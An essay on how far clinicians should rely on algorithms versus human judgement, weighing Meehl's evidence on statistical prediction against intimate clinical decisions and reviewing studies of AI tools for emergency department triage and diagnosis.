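# When algorithms should give way to human judgement in health care: triage, allocation and intimate clinical decisions

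## The argument that reliance on algorithms should depend on the kind of medical decision

Hospitals, insurers and health services use algorithms to estimate which patients will get worse, to rank people for scarce treatment and, increasingly, to talk with patients. Writers on medical ethics disagree about how far clinicians should rely on these tools. A common answer is that a tool may sort or rank large numbers of patients, but people should keep the decisions that depend on one patient's values, fears or relationships. This answer could be called the proportionality principle, because the weight given to an algorithm varies with the kind of decision and its context.

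Under the proportionality principle, a computer can play a large part in triage, the sorting of patients by urgency, but only a small part in an intimate clinical encounter, whose outcome depends on the patient's values, fears or relationships. In triage, a nurse might have to decide which of forty people waiting in an emergency department sees a doctor first. In an intimate clinical encounter, a man dying of cancer might have to decide whether to have more chemotherapy. Another course might give him a few extra weeks but would make many of them miserable. His wife wants him to try it. He is not sure what he wants, partly because nobody has yet asked him what he is afraid of.

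### Scores, language models and levels of automation

A risk score is a number, computed from patient data, that estimates the chance of an outcome such as death or admission to hospital. The arithmetic can be very simple. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) describes a 1928 study of parole in Illinois, in which the sociologist Ernest Burgess took 21 facts about each of 3,000 offenders and used the number that were favourable as his forecast. Most current scores weight the facts, often with weights that a computer has fitted to the records of past patients, but they still give each patient one number on a common scale.

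Developers train a language model on a vast body of writing to predict what comes next, then train it further to give answers that people find useful. It can then take a patient's history, explain a diagnosis or reply to someone who is frightened. Language models challenge the argument much more than risk scores do, because they can hold a conversation about dying rather than just inform one.

Either kind of tool can have more or less power over what happens. The health lawyer Hannah van Kolfschooten (2024), in *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right*, distinguishes three levels of automation. With assisting AI, software labels a photograph of a skin lesion benign or malignant, and the doctor looks at both the picture and the label before making the diagnosis. This is decision support, which a person may follow or set aside. With partial automation, the software sorts scans into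 positive and negative and shows the doctor only the borderline ones. With full automation, no person is involved. One example is an insulin pump that learns its wearer's habits and sets the dose, which van Kolfschooten in 2024 still regarded as something for developers to build. Partial automation can also produce an automated decision, meaning one that takes effect without a person judging the individual case, as when the software files a patient's scan as clearly negative.

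### The argument, premise by premise

Set out in steps, the case for the proportionality principle runs roughly like this:

1. Triage compares many patients on a common scale, needs consistency from one patient and one shift to the next, and has outcomes that someone can measure afterwards.
2. In an intimate encounter the right outcome depends on the patient's values, and those often emerge only in the talk itself.
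3. Being heard by a person who can answer for what follows is part of the care.
4. So clinicians should rely on algorithms more in triage than in intimate encounters.

Supporters often add a practical premise, that automating the sorting frees staff time for the talking.

The evidence for trusting formulas with large-scale sorting is older than most of the tools. In 1954 Paul Meehl, a Minnesota psychologist who also practised psychotherapy, gathered the studies that compared clinicians' predictions with statistical ones. According to the extracts in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, he counted 16 to 20 studies, depending on how strictly they are selected, and in all but one the formula did about as well as the clinicians or better. The individual results were untidy, and the parole study is typical. When two prison psychiatrists predicted success, they were right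 85 and 80 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for Burgess's count. When they predicted failure, they were right 30 and 51 per cent of the time, compared with 69 per cent for the count, even though they could leave out doubtful cases.

By 1996 Grove and Meehl had gathered 136 studies of health and human behaviour that compared formulas with clinicians. The formula was clearly more accurate in 64, the clinicians were in 8, and the two were about equal in the other 64. A difference counted as clear if it was at least roughly 60 per cent correct against 50. The clinicians had more information than the formula in most of the studies and never had less, and their experience made little or no difference. The review was partly meant to find areas where clinicians do better, but the 8 studies that favoured them had nothing obvious in common. *Clinical versus statistical prediction*, a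 later appraisal, judged that Meehl's early conclusion had held up extremely well.

One reply is that medicine treats individuals, and *Will AI Replace Physicians in the Near Future?* points out that a system with 90 per cent accuracy still harms a good number of people. This cannot be a reason to prefer a doctor with 80 per cent accuracy on the same cases, who gets twice as many wrong.

The studies do not justify relying on algorithms for every medical decision. Meehl noted in 1954 that nearly all the studies he reviewed concerned success in training, reoffending, or recovery from a major psychosis, so a triage tool needs its own evidence. Each study also needed an outcome that people could check, such as whether a parolee reoffended. People can check whether the man with cancer lives nine weeks or fourteen, but that does not settle whether the extra five were worth having.

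Nor does a measurable outcome make a score free of values, as a bit of arithmetic from Meehl (1956), in *Wanted—A Good Cookbook*, brings out. Suppose a test picks up 85 per cent of psychotic patients and wrongly flags 15 per cent of the others, in a clinic where one patient in ten is psychotic. Out of 1,000 patients it flags 85 of the 100 who are psychotic and 135 of the 900 who are not. Those 135 are false positives, and they outnumber the correct flags. Add the 15 psychotic patients whom the test misses, the false negatives, and the clinic has made 150 mistakes. A psychologist who threw the test away and called nobody psychotic would have made 100. With P for the share of patients who have the condition, Q for the share who do not, p1 for the test's hit rate and p2 for its false positive rate, the test reduces mistakes only if

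P/Q > p2/p1.

Here the left side is about 0.11 and the right side about 0.18. A perfectly valid test makes the clinic worse.

Meehl added a qualification. The sum treats missed cases and false alarms as equally bad, and anyone who disagrees has to specify how many false alarms are worth one missed case. Nobody would accept equal weights in a waiting room, because a missed heart attack is far worse than a needless trip to the front of the queue. How much worse is a moral question, and whoever sets the threshold of a triage score answers it for every patient at once. Both kinds of decision in the argument therefore involve values. The difference is that in triage someone can fix the values beforehand, for everybody and in public, which is impossible with the man upstairs.

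Meehl came close to the proportionality principle himself. Introspection about his work as a therapist had persuaded him that clinicians have abilities that come from being the same sort of creature as their clients, and that forecasting was a poor place to look for them. But the same lecture proposes a "cookbook" for describing personalities, with which a clerk-typist would look up a patient's test profile and copy out the matching description. He granted that every patient is unique, but argued that a clinician who departs from the cookbook does not know which departures will help and which will hurt. *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* reproduces a passage from thirty years later in which he answered the complaint that equations dehumanise people. He thought it unethical to charge someone more for a worse forecast, and called the forecaster's warmer feeling about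 it "a shabby excuse". This is a good answer to clinicians who forecast by intuition because they enjoy it. It has less force when patients are trying to find out what they want, because nobody is then forecasting anything.

The premise that patients work out their values through conversation needs more defence than it usually gets. If patients arrived with finished preferences, a questionnaire could collect them and software could match them to treatments. *What Are Humans Doing in the Loop?* rejects this picture. It borrows the idea of reasoners as "fellow workers" from Onora O'Neill's work on Kant, and asks clinicians to treat patients as partners in working out what a tool's output means. Much of the literature instead treats patients as people whose preferences somebody must add at the end.

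A related argument, specific to primary care, starts from the philosopher Albert Borgmann's comparison of a hearth with central heating. Central heating supplies warmth at the flick of a switch, but without the skill, the shared work and the household gathered in one room that went with a fire. Software that supplied diagnosis and treatment in the same way would leave out the work doctor and patient do together to decide how to proceed. Some electronic record systems already move general practice in that direction. When a patient turns fifty, for example, an alert prompts the doctor to order a colonoscopy, whatever the patient thinks of it. This example is a slight problem for the proportionality principle because it shows that the kind of decision is not always known in advance. Cancer screening looks like a sorting task, with large numbers of patients, one rule and deaths that can be counted,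 but it becomes a different kind of decision when a particular patient has a reason to refuse.

Defenders of the family doctor have also drawn on Hubert Dreyfus, who argued that human skill depends on a body, an upbringing and long experience that no one can write down as rules. One of his examples was the sentence "Mary saw a dog in the window; she wanted it". Programs of the time could not tell whether Mary wanted the dog or the window, but language models now handle such sentences easily. A defence of human judgement that rests on what machines cannot do holds only until they can do it, and this also applies to van Kolfschooten's remark that AI is still incapable of empathy. The New Statesman (2025) reviewed a book whose author argues that AI should replace doctors, at least in primary care, because it would be more consistent, better at picking up subtle signs and even more empathetic.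 The reviewer calls the idea dangerous, but showing that it is will take more than pointing to a skill machines currently lack.

The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum conceded that computers can make psychiatric judgments, perhaps even correct ones, but argued that "they ought not be given such tasks", as quoted in *Judging Computation*. His objection would therefore remain even if computers improved. According to the Social Science Research Council's page *Computer Power and Human Reason*, his 1976 book separates deciding, which is computation that someone can program, from choosing, which takes judgement and can include things like emotion. He also worried, according to *The Limits of Computation*, about programs that simulate sympathy while following an instrumental logic.

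The premise about being heard has to rest on something like the oncologist's responsibility for her advice. Even if a program spoke to the man with cancer as kindly and aptly as his oncologist did, only she would have to stand by her advice, to him and later perhaps to his widow. Kao (2025), in *What Makes a Good Physician?*, writes that patients expect comfort, compassion and empathy from physicians as well as skill and judgement. How much of the comfort depends on an answerable person providing it is partly an empirical question, but philosophers have tended to assume the answer.

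The practical premise may be the easiest to get wrong. Software that speeds up sorting frees some minutes, which a manager can use for conversation or for a longer list of patients. Only measurement, for instance in emergency departments, can show which happens. Digital services can also take money away from ordinary care. *Multi Scale Ethics* (Smallman, 2022) describes GP at Hand, an app that promised National Health Service patients in England a doctor within minutes. Local health planners cited its £21 million bill as a key reason for proposed cuts to morning, evening and weekend appointments at ordinary surgeries. The app gave some busy people a quick consultation, but Smallman's neighbours protested against the cuts by lying down in the town square in bandages and fake wounds.

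Smallman concludes from this case that an ethical review should look at a technology's effects on six scales: the individual, groups and communities, the institution, the nation, the globe, and time. Such a review can find problems that the proportionality principle misses, because that principle considers only the kind of decision. A tool can suit the task it performs and still take money from the conversations it was meant to make room for.

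### Stakes or intimacy

*What computers shouldn't do*, a University of St Andrews lecture slide, lists law cases, psychotherapy and battlefield planning as Weizenbaum's examples of decisions to keep from computers. Intimacy is a reason to keep psychotherapy in human hands, but battlefield planning isn't intimate, so the reason there must be different, presumably that its mistakes kill people. Writers on medical AI often fail to separate these two reasons.

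UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the most official text on the subject, makes reliance on AI depend on the stakes of the decision. The organisation's member states adopted it in November 2021. Under paragraph 25, part of the principle "Proportionality and Do No Harm", the use of AI must not exceed what a legitimate aim requires and should be appropriate to the context. Paragraph 26 calls for "final human determination" where a decision has an impact that is irreversible or hard to reverse, or may involve life and death. Paragraph 36 lets people cede control to AI in limited contexts for the sake of efficacy, but adds: "As a rule, life and death decisions should not be ceded to AI systems." States apply the Recommendation voluntarily, whereas the duties of human oversight in European law are binding. The three paragraphs do not mention fear, relationships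 or patients who do not yet know what they want.

On the case of the dying man the two readings agree. They come apart elsewhere:

| Decision | Does a person decide, going by stakes? | Does a person decide, going by intimacy? |
|---|---|---|
| Order of patients in an emergency waiting room | Yes | Not necessarily |
| More chemotherapy for a dying patient | Yes | Yes |
| What to work on in therapy for mild loneliness | Not necessarily | Yes |
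| Timing of reminders for routine check-ups | Not necessarily | Not necessarily |

Triage is the hard case. It is large in scale and impersonal, which makes it the standard example of a task for algorithms, but patients can die while waiting, so it also falls under UNESCO's wording on life-and-death decisions. Anyone who would reserve high-stakes decisions for humans has to face the possibility that the formula is more accurate than the nurse, in which case relying on the nurse would lead to the most deaths precisely where lives are at stake. If intimacy is the criterion instead, a machine may decide who waits without human supervision, and one badly chosen threshold would then repeat the same mistake all day.

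The usual compromise lets the algorithm rank and gives a person the final say. *What Are Humans Doing in the Loop?* argues that regulators often seem to expect that simply adding a person will combine the strengths of both, without saying what kind of reasoning that person should do. A study in Meehl's 1954 review gives this criticism some support. In it, 14 counsellors forecast the first-year grades of 543 students, and counsellors who had seen a formula's forecast tended to do worse than the formula alone. The result was of borderline significance and concerned college grades, so it should not carry much weight by itself. A nurse with the final say could wrongly override the algorithm, or could show the opposite failure, automation bias, by following its output even when other evidence contradicts it.

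Maccaro (2026), in *Algorithmic ethics and healthcare pluralism*, approaches the compromise from the clinician's side. Fear of liability and a preference for standardisation can make an algorithm's recommendation authoritative by default, so that only doctors who disagree with it have to justify themselves. Maccaro instead proposes technological subsidiarity, a principle adapted from political theory that requires digital tools to support contextual judgement, not supplant it. Decisions should stay wherever contextual reasoning, knowledge of the relationships involved and local expertise are strongest. This draws the line by who knows the situation, and that person may be a triage nurse, so the principle differs from the intimacy reading despite sounding similar. Part of the case for it comes from fieldwork in Benin, where nurses sorting sick children relied on what parents told them. If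 that pattern is general, the premise that triage happens on one common scale is too simple.

### Who decides and who talks

Phrases like "keeping the human touch" obscure the difference between making a decision and speaking to the patient. Software can do one while a person does the other. *AI and Its Shifting Roles in the Therapeutic Relationship* describes software that searches stored data for people at risk of a disease and notifies a physician, who then has to find them, tell them and discuss what they could do. In triage, the roles can be reversed, with a chatbot asking the questions and a nurse setting the priority.

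Doctors' own views of AI vary with the kind of decision. In *Resident Physicians’ Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Implications for Medical Education*, residents, who are doctors in specialist training, said AI should not take over empathic communication, explaining a diagnosis or discussing bad news. *Investigating the Potential Effects of Medical AI Systems on Physician Autonomy*, which piloted an interview guide, asked about decisions rather than communication. Every participant opposed AI replacing physicians as clinical decision-makers, but they disagreed about whether AI is capable of triage. These views call for some caution, since Meehl listed fear of losing work among the reasons clinicians resist formulas.

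In the waiting room, deciding can be separated from talking to patients. A score can set the order in which patients are seen while a nurse explains the wait and watches for anyone who is getting worse. It is much less clear that the two can be separated at the bedside. If a patient forms his view of chemotherapy while talking about it, whoever he talks to is already helping to decide, and a rule that reserves only the final signature for a doctor doesn't cover most of how the decision is made.

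Whether the proportionality principle draws its line in the right place depends on facts that the argument takes for granted. It would lose ground if algorithms did serious damage at ranking, the task it assigns to them, or if patients did well with machines in intimate matters. The questions to put to actual systems are these:

- Does the tool sort patients better than the staff did, and by the thing that matters? Many tools predict a proxy, a quantity that is easier to record, such as past spending in place of need.
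- Who chose the trade-offs inside the ranking, and can the people on the list contest them?
- Where a person has the last word, does that person judge the case or approve the output?
- Does time saved on sorting reach the patients who need to talk?
- When a chatbot helps someone with an intimate problem, what is lost because nobody answers for it?
- Do patients want a human in the same places where the ethicists do?

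## Sorting patients on arrival in emergency departments

Emergency departments cannot treat people in the order they arrive, so a nurse meets each new patient for a few minutes and assigns a priority. Most American hospitals use the Emergency Severity Index, which runs from 1 (most urgent) to 5 (least urgent). According to *Does Provider Identity at Triage Improve Machine Learning Prediction of Hospital Admission?*, the level depends on how the patient presents, how much care the nurse expects the patient to need in the department, and the nurse's clinical judgement.

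The nurse works through a short series of questions. A patient who needs an immediate life-saving intervention, such as a breathing tube, goes to level 1. Patients who could not safely wait, are newly confused or are in severe pain go to level 2. For everyone else, the nurse estimates how many kinds of resource the visit will take, such as blood tests, scans and intravenous fluids. Two or more means level 3, one means level 4 and none means level 5. Dangerous vital signs can move a patient from level 3 up to level 2.

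Level 3 therefore reflects workload more than danger. A healthy man of thirty with a kidney stone and a woman of eighty whose vague stomach ache is the start of a blocked bowel both need a blood test and a scan. Both go to level 3, the most common level, and may wait for hours. *Comparing Machine Learning and Nurse Predictions for Hospital Admissions in a Multisite* (Nover, Bai and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors at the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York admitted 64.8 per cent of level 1 patients, 38.6 per cent of level 2, 16.0 per cent of level 3, 1.9 per cent of level 4 and 0.5 per cent of level 5. About one level 3 patient in six was therefore ill enough to be admitted, but those patients cannot be identified from their triage level.

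Nurses also make many mistakes with the scale. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (2026) cites a study of more than five million visits in which staff put about 33 per cent of the most urgent cases at the wrong level. Black men were 41 per cent more likely than white women to get too low a priority. Any triage tool has to improve on this record.

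### How TriageGO recommends a level

Researchers at Johns Hopkins University developed TriageGO, a decision-support tool meant to divide the middle group of patients. As Levin, Steinhart and colleagues describe in *AI-Based Triage Decision Support*, the nurse records what nurses record anyway: age, sex, how the patient arrived, the main complaint, current medical problems, and vital signs (heart rate, breathing rate, oxygen saturation, temperature and systolic blood pressure). A model fitted to that hospital's past patients then estimates three risks: critical care (death in hospital or a stay in intensive care), emergency surgery within 12 hours of leaving the department, and admission to hospital for any reason.

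The software turns these risks into a level from 1 to 5. If the chance of critical care or emergency surgery passes a set threshold, it recommends level 1 or 2. Otherwise it recommends 3, 4 or 5 based on the chance of admission. The recommendation appears on the nurse's screen within seconds, with a few sentences on which facts raised or lowered the estimate. The nurse then assigns the level that seems right, whether or not it matches the recommendation.

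For the two patients at level 3, this is an improvement in principle. They need the same number of tests, but the woman's age and medical history make her much more likely to be admitted, so the tool can separate her from the man with the kidney stone.

But admission is an imperfect proxy for urgency. Someone with a severe allergic reaction may need an injection within minutes to survive, then go home the same evening. More than a third of the level 1 patients at Mount Sinai were not admitted, some presumably because staff dealt with the emergency on the spot. Frail patients with nobody at home may need a bed without needing to see a doctor quickly. The thresholds for critical care and surgery cover part of this gap, but they miss patients who are in danger only until somebody treats them.

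### What changed when nurses used it

Taylor and colleagues tested the tool at three emergency departments of the Yale New Haven Health System and published the results in *NEJM AI* in 2025. Their non-randomised quality-improvement study compared the 180 days before each department introduced the tool with the 180 days afterwards, covering 174,648 visits in total. Levin and colleagues reanalysed the data for their economic evaluation, which repeats the main operational results.

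After the change, the share of patients whom nurses placed at level 3 fell from 48.8 to 39.7 per cent, while the share at levels 4 and 5 rose from 23.9 to 35.4 per cent. Subtracting these patients from the totals leaves 22,769 at levels 1 and 2 before the change and 22,721 after it, although the departments were seeing more people. The net movement was therefore from level 3 to levels 4 and 5, and into the fast-track areas where staff treat minor problems without a bed. This is good for patients with minor injuries such as a sprained wrist, but whether it is safe depends on how many of the people newly placed at levels 4 and 5 turned out to be seriously ill.

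The median stay in the department fell from 311 minutes to 292. After adjusting for differences between the periods, the researchers attributed 15.6 of those 19 minutes to the tool. That figure deserves some caution, because a before-and-after study also picks up everything else that changed. The first department started using the tool in May 2021, so its "before" period probably included the pandemic winter, when many people stayed away from hospitals, and statistical adjustment cannot fully remove a difference like that.

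The people reporting the benefits also have a financial stake in them. Johns Hopkins licensed the technology to Radiometer, a subsidiary of the medical company Danaher. Jeremiah Hinson, who co-wrote both the 2025 study and the economic evaluation, is entitled to royalties and works for another Danaher subsidiary, as does Scott Levin. Andrew Taylor, who led the 2025 study, reports research funding from a third subsidiary. Danaher paid for the economic evaluation. These ties don't make the results wrong, but a randomised trial by researchers with no financial stake would be stronger evidence than another analysis of the same visits.

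### The wider evidence, and the price of a false alarm

TriageGO is one of many such models. Ashour and El-Banna (2026) reviewed 27 studies of triage with AI or other digital tools, and pooled the four that tested how well a model picked out adults who would deteriorate or need critical care. The pooled AUC was 0.874, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This means that, given a random patient who had one of these outcomes and a random patient who did not, the models would on average rank the first as higher risk about 87% of the time. In a new hospital, the AUC would probably be between 0.80 and 0.92. Four studies compared a model with ordinary triage on the same patients, and the model's AUC was 0.065 to 0.120 higher.

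A good AUC means that a model ranks patients well. Patients are affected by the alarms, however, and the AUC does not determine the threshold for raising them. Ashour and El-Banna therefore worked out a scenario for 10,000 visits, with assumed values for the alarm thresholds and the share of critically ill patients. Under those assumptions, AI-assisted triage would miss 12 to 38 fewer critical cases and raise 45 to 120 more false alarms.

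A department that sees 200 people a day reaches 10,000 visits in fifty days. Its staff would catch roughly one more critical patient every four days by the low estimate, and about three every four days by the high estimate. They would also rush one or two people a day to the front unnecessarily. Depending on how the two ranges combine, there would be between 1.2 and 10 false alarms for each extra critical patient caught.

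Most people would accept even the worst of those ratios to avoid missing an emergency. But in a full department, each false alarm takes a bed, and the person who would have had it waits longer. If that person is the woman with the blocked bowel, the false alarm harms her. Meehl's question of how many false alarms are worth accepting to avoid one missed case has no general answer here, because a false alarm does more harm when the queue is longer. A threshold that is sensible when the department is quiet might therefore be wrong when it is busy.

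The review also notes that many of the studies did not test their model at other hospitals or report whether, for example, 20 per cent of patients given a 20 per cent risk had the predicted outcome. Ashour and El-Banna conclude that a model's ability to rank patients well does not establish that using it improves their outcomes, and they want prospective studies at several sites before hospitals use such tools routinely.

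### A model against 574 nurses

The largest direct comparison between nurses and a model comes from Mount Sinai. In September and October 2024, Nover and colleagues had triage nurses at six hospitals predict, yes or no, whether each adult patient would be admitted. The researchers compared 574 nurses' predictions for 46,912 visits with those of a model they had trained on earlier visits to the same hospitals.

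| | Nurses | Model, alarm set at a 30% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Correct overall | 81.6% | 85.4% |
| Admitted patients correctly predicted | 64.8% | 70.8% |
| "Will be admitted" predictions that came true | 52.2% | 60.6% |

The overall accuracy figures for both the nurses and the model are less impressive than they look, because the published rates imply that doctors admitted only about a fifth of these patients. A nurse who answered no every time would have been right about 80 per cent of the time. The second row is more informative. It suggests that the model picked out roughly 550 more of the admitted patients than the nurses did over the two months, with fewer false alarms.

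Meehl's old result holds in a modern emergency department, with two large qualifications. First, the nurses were predicting admission, which helps a hospital plan its beds but does not determine who should see a doctor first. Second, the model's inputs included the nurses' notes and the severity level they had assigned, which was among its strongest predictors. The model's advantage came largely from making better use of the nurses' observations than the nurses did themselves. A hospital that dropped its triage nurses because of this result would lose some of the model's inputs.

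Nover and colleagues also combined the model's and nurses' predictions by a vote. The model alone, now with its alarm threshold at a 50 per cent chance, was right 86.7 per cent of the time, slightly more often than the combination, at 86.2 per cent. But a vote gives the nurse's opinion the same weight for every patient, so it would hide any group of patients for whom nurses' predictions are better than the model's.

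### Diagnosis at the front door

The most widely reported result of 2026 concerns diagnosis rather than sorting. In April, Brodeur and colleagues published a study in *Science* that included 76 emergency patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. They asked OpenAI's language model o1 and two experienced physicians to list likely diagnoses from the patients' records. Other physicians scored the lists without knowing who or what had produced them. According to epocrates, the model's list at triage was right or very nearly right in 67.1 per cent of cases (51 patients), against 50.0 per cent (38) and 55.3 per cent (42) for the two physicians.

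Adam Rodman, one of the study's authors, stressed in Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) that the model handled the messy data of a real department. Its lead over physicians was largest when the least information was available. Eastern Eye's *AI does better than doctors at diagnosing emergencies, finds new study* reports that, with fuller records, diagnostic accuracy was 82 per cent for the model and 70 to 79 per cent for the physicians. allenlimd's *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks* points out that the difference was no longer statistically significant by the time of admission. Both the model and the physicians in the comparison had only text to work from, whereas doctors in a real department are not limited to text.

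OpenAI had already replaced o1 with much stronger models by the time the study appeared, so it would be unwise to defend human triage on the grounds that doctors are better at diagnosis.

However, none of this tested the model's ability to decide who should be seen first. Eastern Eye describes a Boston patient with a blood clot in the lungs whose doctors thought the medication was failing, while the model correctly pointed to lupus as the cause. That diagnosis would have made little difference to the patient's place in the queue, because a patient with a clot in the lungs goes to the front whatever caused it. A nurse can also see that a grey, sweating man needs a doctor immediately without knowing what is wrong with him. Patients seem to distinguish between the two tasks as well, since they distrust AI in triage more than in diagnosis.

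### What accuracy can settle

When people agree on which outcome matters and how bad each kind of mistake is, they can choose between methods by comparing their accuracy. But a single accuracy figure already gives each kind of mistake a weight, which is usually a poor reflection of how bad that mistake is.

In *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024) studied 3,617 people who came to emergency departments with bleeding in the stomach or bowel. They use "triage" to mean deciding whether to admit a patient or send the patient home. Doctors often base this decision partly on the Glasgow-Blatchford Score, which adds up points for nine factors such as blood pressure, haemoglobin and liver disease. About 42 per cent of the patients had a bad outcome, meaning they needed an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went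 home and had to come back within 30 days.

| Who gets a bed | Share of patients admitted | Correct overall | Patients with a bad outcome who were admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians decide | 86% | 55% | 99% |
| Score above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% |
| Score above 2 | 73% | 66% | 97% |
| Score above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% |

The rule in the bottom row has the highest overall accuracy and the physicians have the lowest (79 per cent against 55), but the rule sends home 27 of every 100 patients who go on to have a bad outcome. The physicians admitted many patients unnecessarily because they treated a missed bleed as far worse than an unneeded night in hospital. Clinical guidelines reflect the same priority, since they say a decision rule should catch at least 99 per cent of patients who will have a bad outcome. Higher overall accuracy makes the rule better only if both mistakes are equally bad.

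### Is triage mechanical?

Patient records leave out some information that nurses use in triage and include some that should not count. Under the proportionality principle, one reason for giving triage to algorithms is that it compares patients on a common scale, but this reason is weaker when the scale does not fully reflect the facts that matter.

Basu (2026) argues in *AI Needs to Be Trained to Sort Patients Better* that current systems are good at identifying patients at risk of a heart attack but fail the woman who says she is "just off". Her complaint fits none of the usual categories. A nurse can ask what she means, notice that she is holding on to the counter, or ask her daughter whether she is normally like this. A model that starts from a recorded complaint and vital signs depends on someone having asked and observed these things first.

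Maccaro saw something similar in field studies in Benin, where outside organisations had introduced mobile apps that took nurses through a decision tree to triage children with suspected malaria. Nurses frequently set the recommendations aside and went by the parents' account, the child's appearance, earlier illnesses, recent travel and the time of year. They thought the apps left out information they needed, not that the apps were inaccurate in principle. Health workers in rural maternity care had the same complaint about risk scores that ignored whether a woman could get transport to a hospital, which affects how early she has to set out.

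These observations describe what nurses did, without counts, and do not show that the children benefited. Some of the missing facts would be easy to add to an app, which could look up the season and include a box for recent travel. It would be harder to record how a child looks or how worried a particular mother has to be before she walks to a clinic. The Benin cases are therefore evidence partly against bad apps and partly against the idea that someone can list the relevant facts beforehand.

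How much do clinicians know that the record lacks? Alur and colleagues devised a way to measure it. They first sort patients into groups within which the available algorithms can no longer tell anybody apart. Take a family of formulas, let X be the facts in the record and let Y be 1 if the patient has a bad outcome and 0 if not. A group S counts as indistinguishable if every formula f in the family satisfies

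|Cov(f(X), Y | X in S)| ≤ α.

Cov is the covariance, which measures how far two quantities rise and fall together, and α is a small number. In words, once we know a patient is in the group, no formula in the family adds much to a prediction of whether that patient will come to harm.

Alur and colleagues next look at what the physicians decided within each group. If the patients they admitted came to harm more often than those they sent home, the physicians must have used information that the formulas could not, perhaps a patient's pallor or an inconsistent account of their symptoms. Alur and colleagues prove that, within the group, a simple prediction based on the physician's decision, Ŷ, has a lower mean squared error than any formula in the family, by at least 4 Cov(Y, Ŷ)² − 2α. When the decision carries no extra information, the covariance is zero and the method ignores the decision.

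A family of small decision trees divided the bleeding patients into seven groups. Physicians' decisions still tracked outcomes within these groups, so the physicians knew something that the trees could not extract. Averaged over all the patients, adding the physicians' input reduced the mean squared error only from 0.144 to 0.136, a difference that could be due to chance. The physicians' knowledge was useful mainly for certain patients, especially those in one group.

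That suggests a division of labour that would not emerge from Nover and colleagues' vote or from a general rule about triage. A policy that asked the physician only about that one group, and automated the other 86 per cent of decisions, would cut unnecessary admissions from 77.0 to 53.6 per cent of patients who had no bad outcome. It would catch 97.4 per cent of the patients in danger, which is below the 99 per cent in the guidelines, so Alur and colleagues warn against using it as it stands. Automating admission only for the highest-risk group, 7.6 per cent of patients, would change nothing, because the physicians already admitted all of them.

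The result depends on which formulas are included. Small decision trees that use only ten numbers are easy to outperform, and a language model that read the full notes might pick up some of the information the physicians were using. But researchers can repeat the method with stronger models, and use it to measure which patients can be triaged mechanically instead of arguing about whether triage as a whole is mechanical.

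### When the record contains too much

Giving a model the full notes has its own drawback. Jarrett and colleagues tested this in a paper on "clinically stigmatizing information", published in *npj Digital Medicine* in October 2026. According to UT Southwestern's *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026), they took real emergency records from Stanford Medicine and Beth Israel Deaconess and paired patients who had looked equally ill on arrival, although only one later deteriorated. They asked three open-source language models which patient to prioritise. With neutral records, all three chose correctly at rates well above chance. They then added a single detail to the record and asked again.

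*Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first* (Alexander, 2026) reports results from 221,556 comparisons of patients, covering 18 kinds of detail. A note about the patient's frequent visits to the department turned the model's choice away from the patient who later got worse in up to 9.4 per cent of comparisons. This detail did harm in every model and at both hospitals. A history of psychiatric emergencies had the same effect in up to 9.5 per cent of comparisons. Adding the patient's race, language or insurance status produced no consistent harmful shift, though earlier research might have suggested otherwise. The effects varied greatly between models.

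Stigmatising wording did more damage than neutral wording in every case, by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. This comparison needs some care, because the two versions did not always state the same fact. "Opioid use disorder, on maintenance therapy" describes someone in treatment, while "active IV drug use, heroin, last use today" describes someone who might stop breathing in the waiting room. If anything, this makes the result more worrying, because the second patient has a better claim to be seen quickly, yet the wording lowered the priority of such patients.

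The study compared pairs of patients, not a whole waiting room, and no hospital was using these models on the patients concerned. Still, its finding counts against the hope that an algorithm will be more even-handed than a tired nurse. Emergency staff are known to take frequent visitors ("frequent flyers") less seriously, and models trained on human writing seem to have learned the same bias. A score like TriageGO, which works mostly from vital signs, is less exposed to this bias than a language model reading free text. That is a reason to prefer the simpler tool for ranking patients, even if the language model is better at diagnosis.

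### The nurse's last word

A person has the final say in nearly all these systems. Hospitals rely on this as a safeguard, and so do regulators, since European law treats emergency triage software as high-risk. The usual worry is automation bias. One expert cited by Eastern Eye on the *Science* study feared that doctors would come to rely on the AI instead of thinking for themselves.

The Yale figures show how hard this is to judge from the outside. Nurses there were free to ignore TriageGO, and the levels they assigned changed a great deal after it was introduced, shifting from level 3 to levels 4 and 5. The tool may have drawn their attention to facts they had been underweighting, or they may have got used to clicking on the suggested number. Either would produce the same shift. When the tool is right, nurses who think about each recommendation make the same choices as nurses who accept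 them all. A hospital that wants to know whether its safeguard works should therefore look at how often nurses overrule the tool when it is wrong, and how often they overrule it when it is right.

The Benin nurses had the opposite habit and often set the tool aside. Neither habit is good in itself. Ideally, nurses would overrule the tool for patients about whom they have more information than the tool, and they could at least use Alur and colleagues' method to identify which patients those are likely to be.

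Stigma weakens the safeguard further. Suppose a nurse writes "17 visits in the past 12 months" in the notes, and a language model then recommends a lower priority. The nurse may take this as a second opinion that confirms a first impression, but the recommendation partly reflects the nurse's own wording, so the two judgements are not much of a check on each other.

### Where the saved minutes go

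In Mount Sinai's *AI Could Help Emergency Rooms Predict Admissions, Driving More Timely, Effective Care*, Eyal Klang, a senior author on the study with the 574 nurses, expects the model to free clinical teams from logistics for "the personal, compassionate care that only humans can provide". The study compared two sets of predictions and did not measure how anyone's time was spent.

Levin and colleagues report that the median stay at three Yale emergency departments fell by 19 minutes after the tool was introduced, while visits rose by 7,795, or 9.6 per cent, with no additional staff or space. Multiplying visits by the median stay gives roughly 422,000 patient-hours before the tool and 434,000 after it. Medians are a crude basis for this estimate, but it gives no sign that shorter stays left staff with spare time, since the same staff handled slightly more patient-hours, spread over more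 people.

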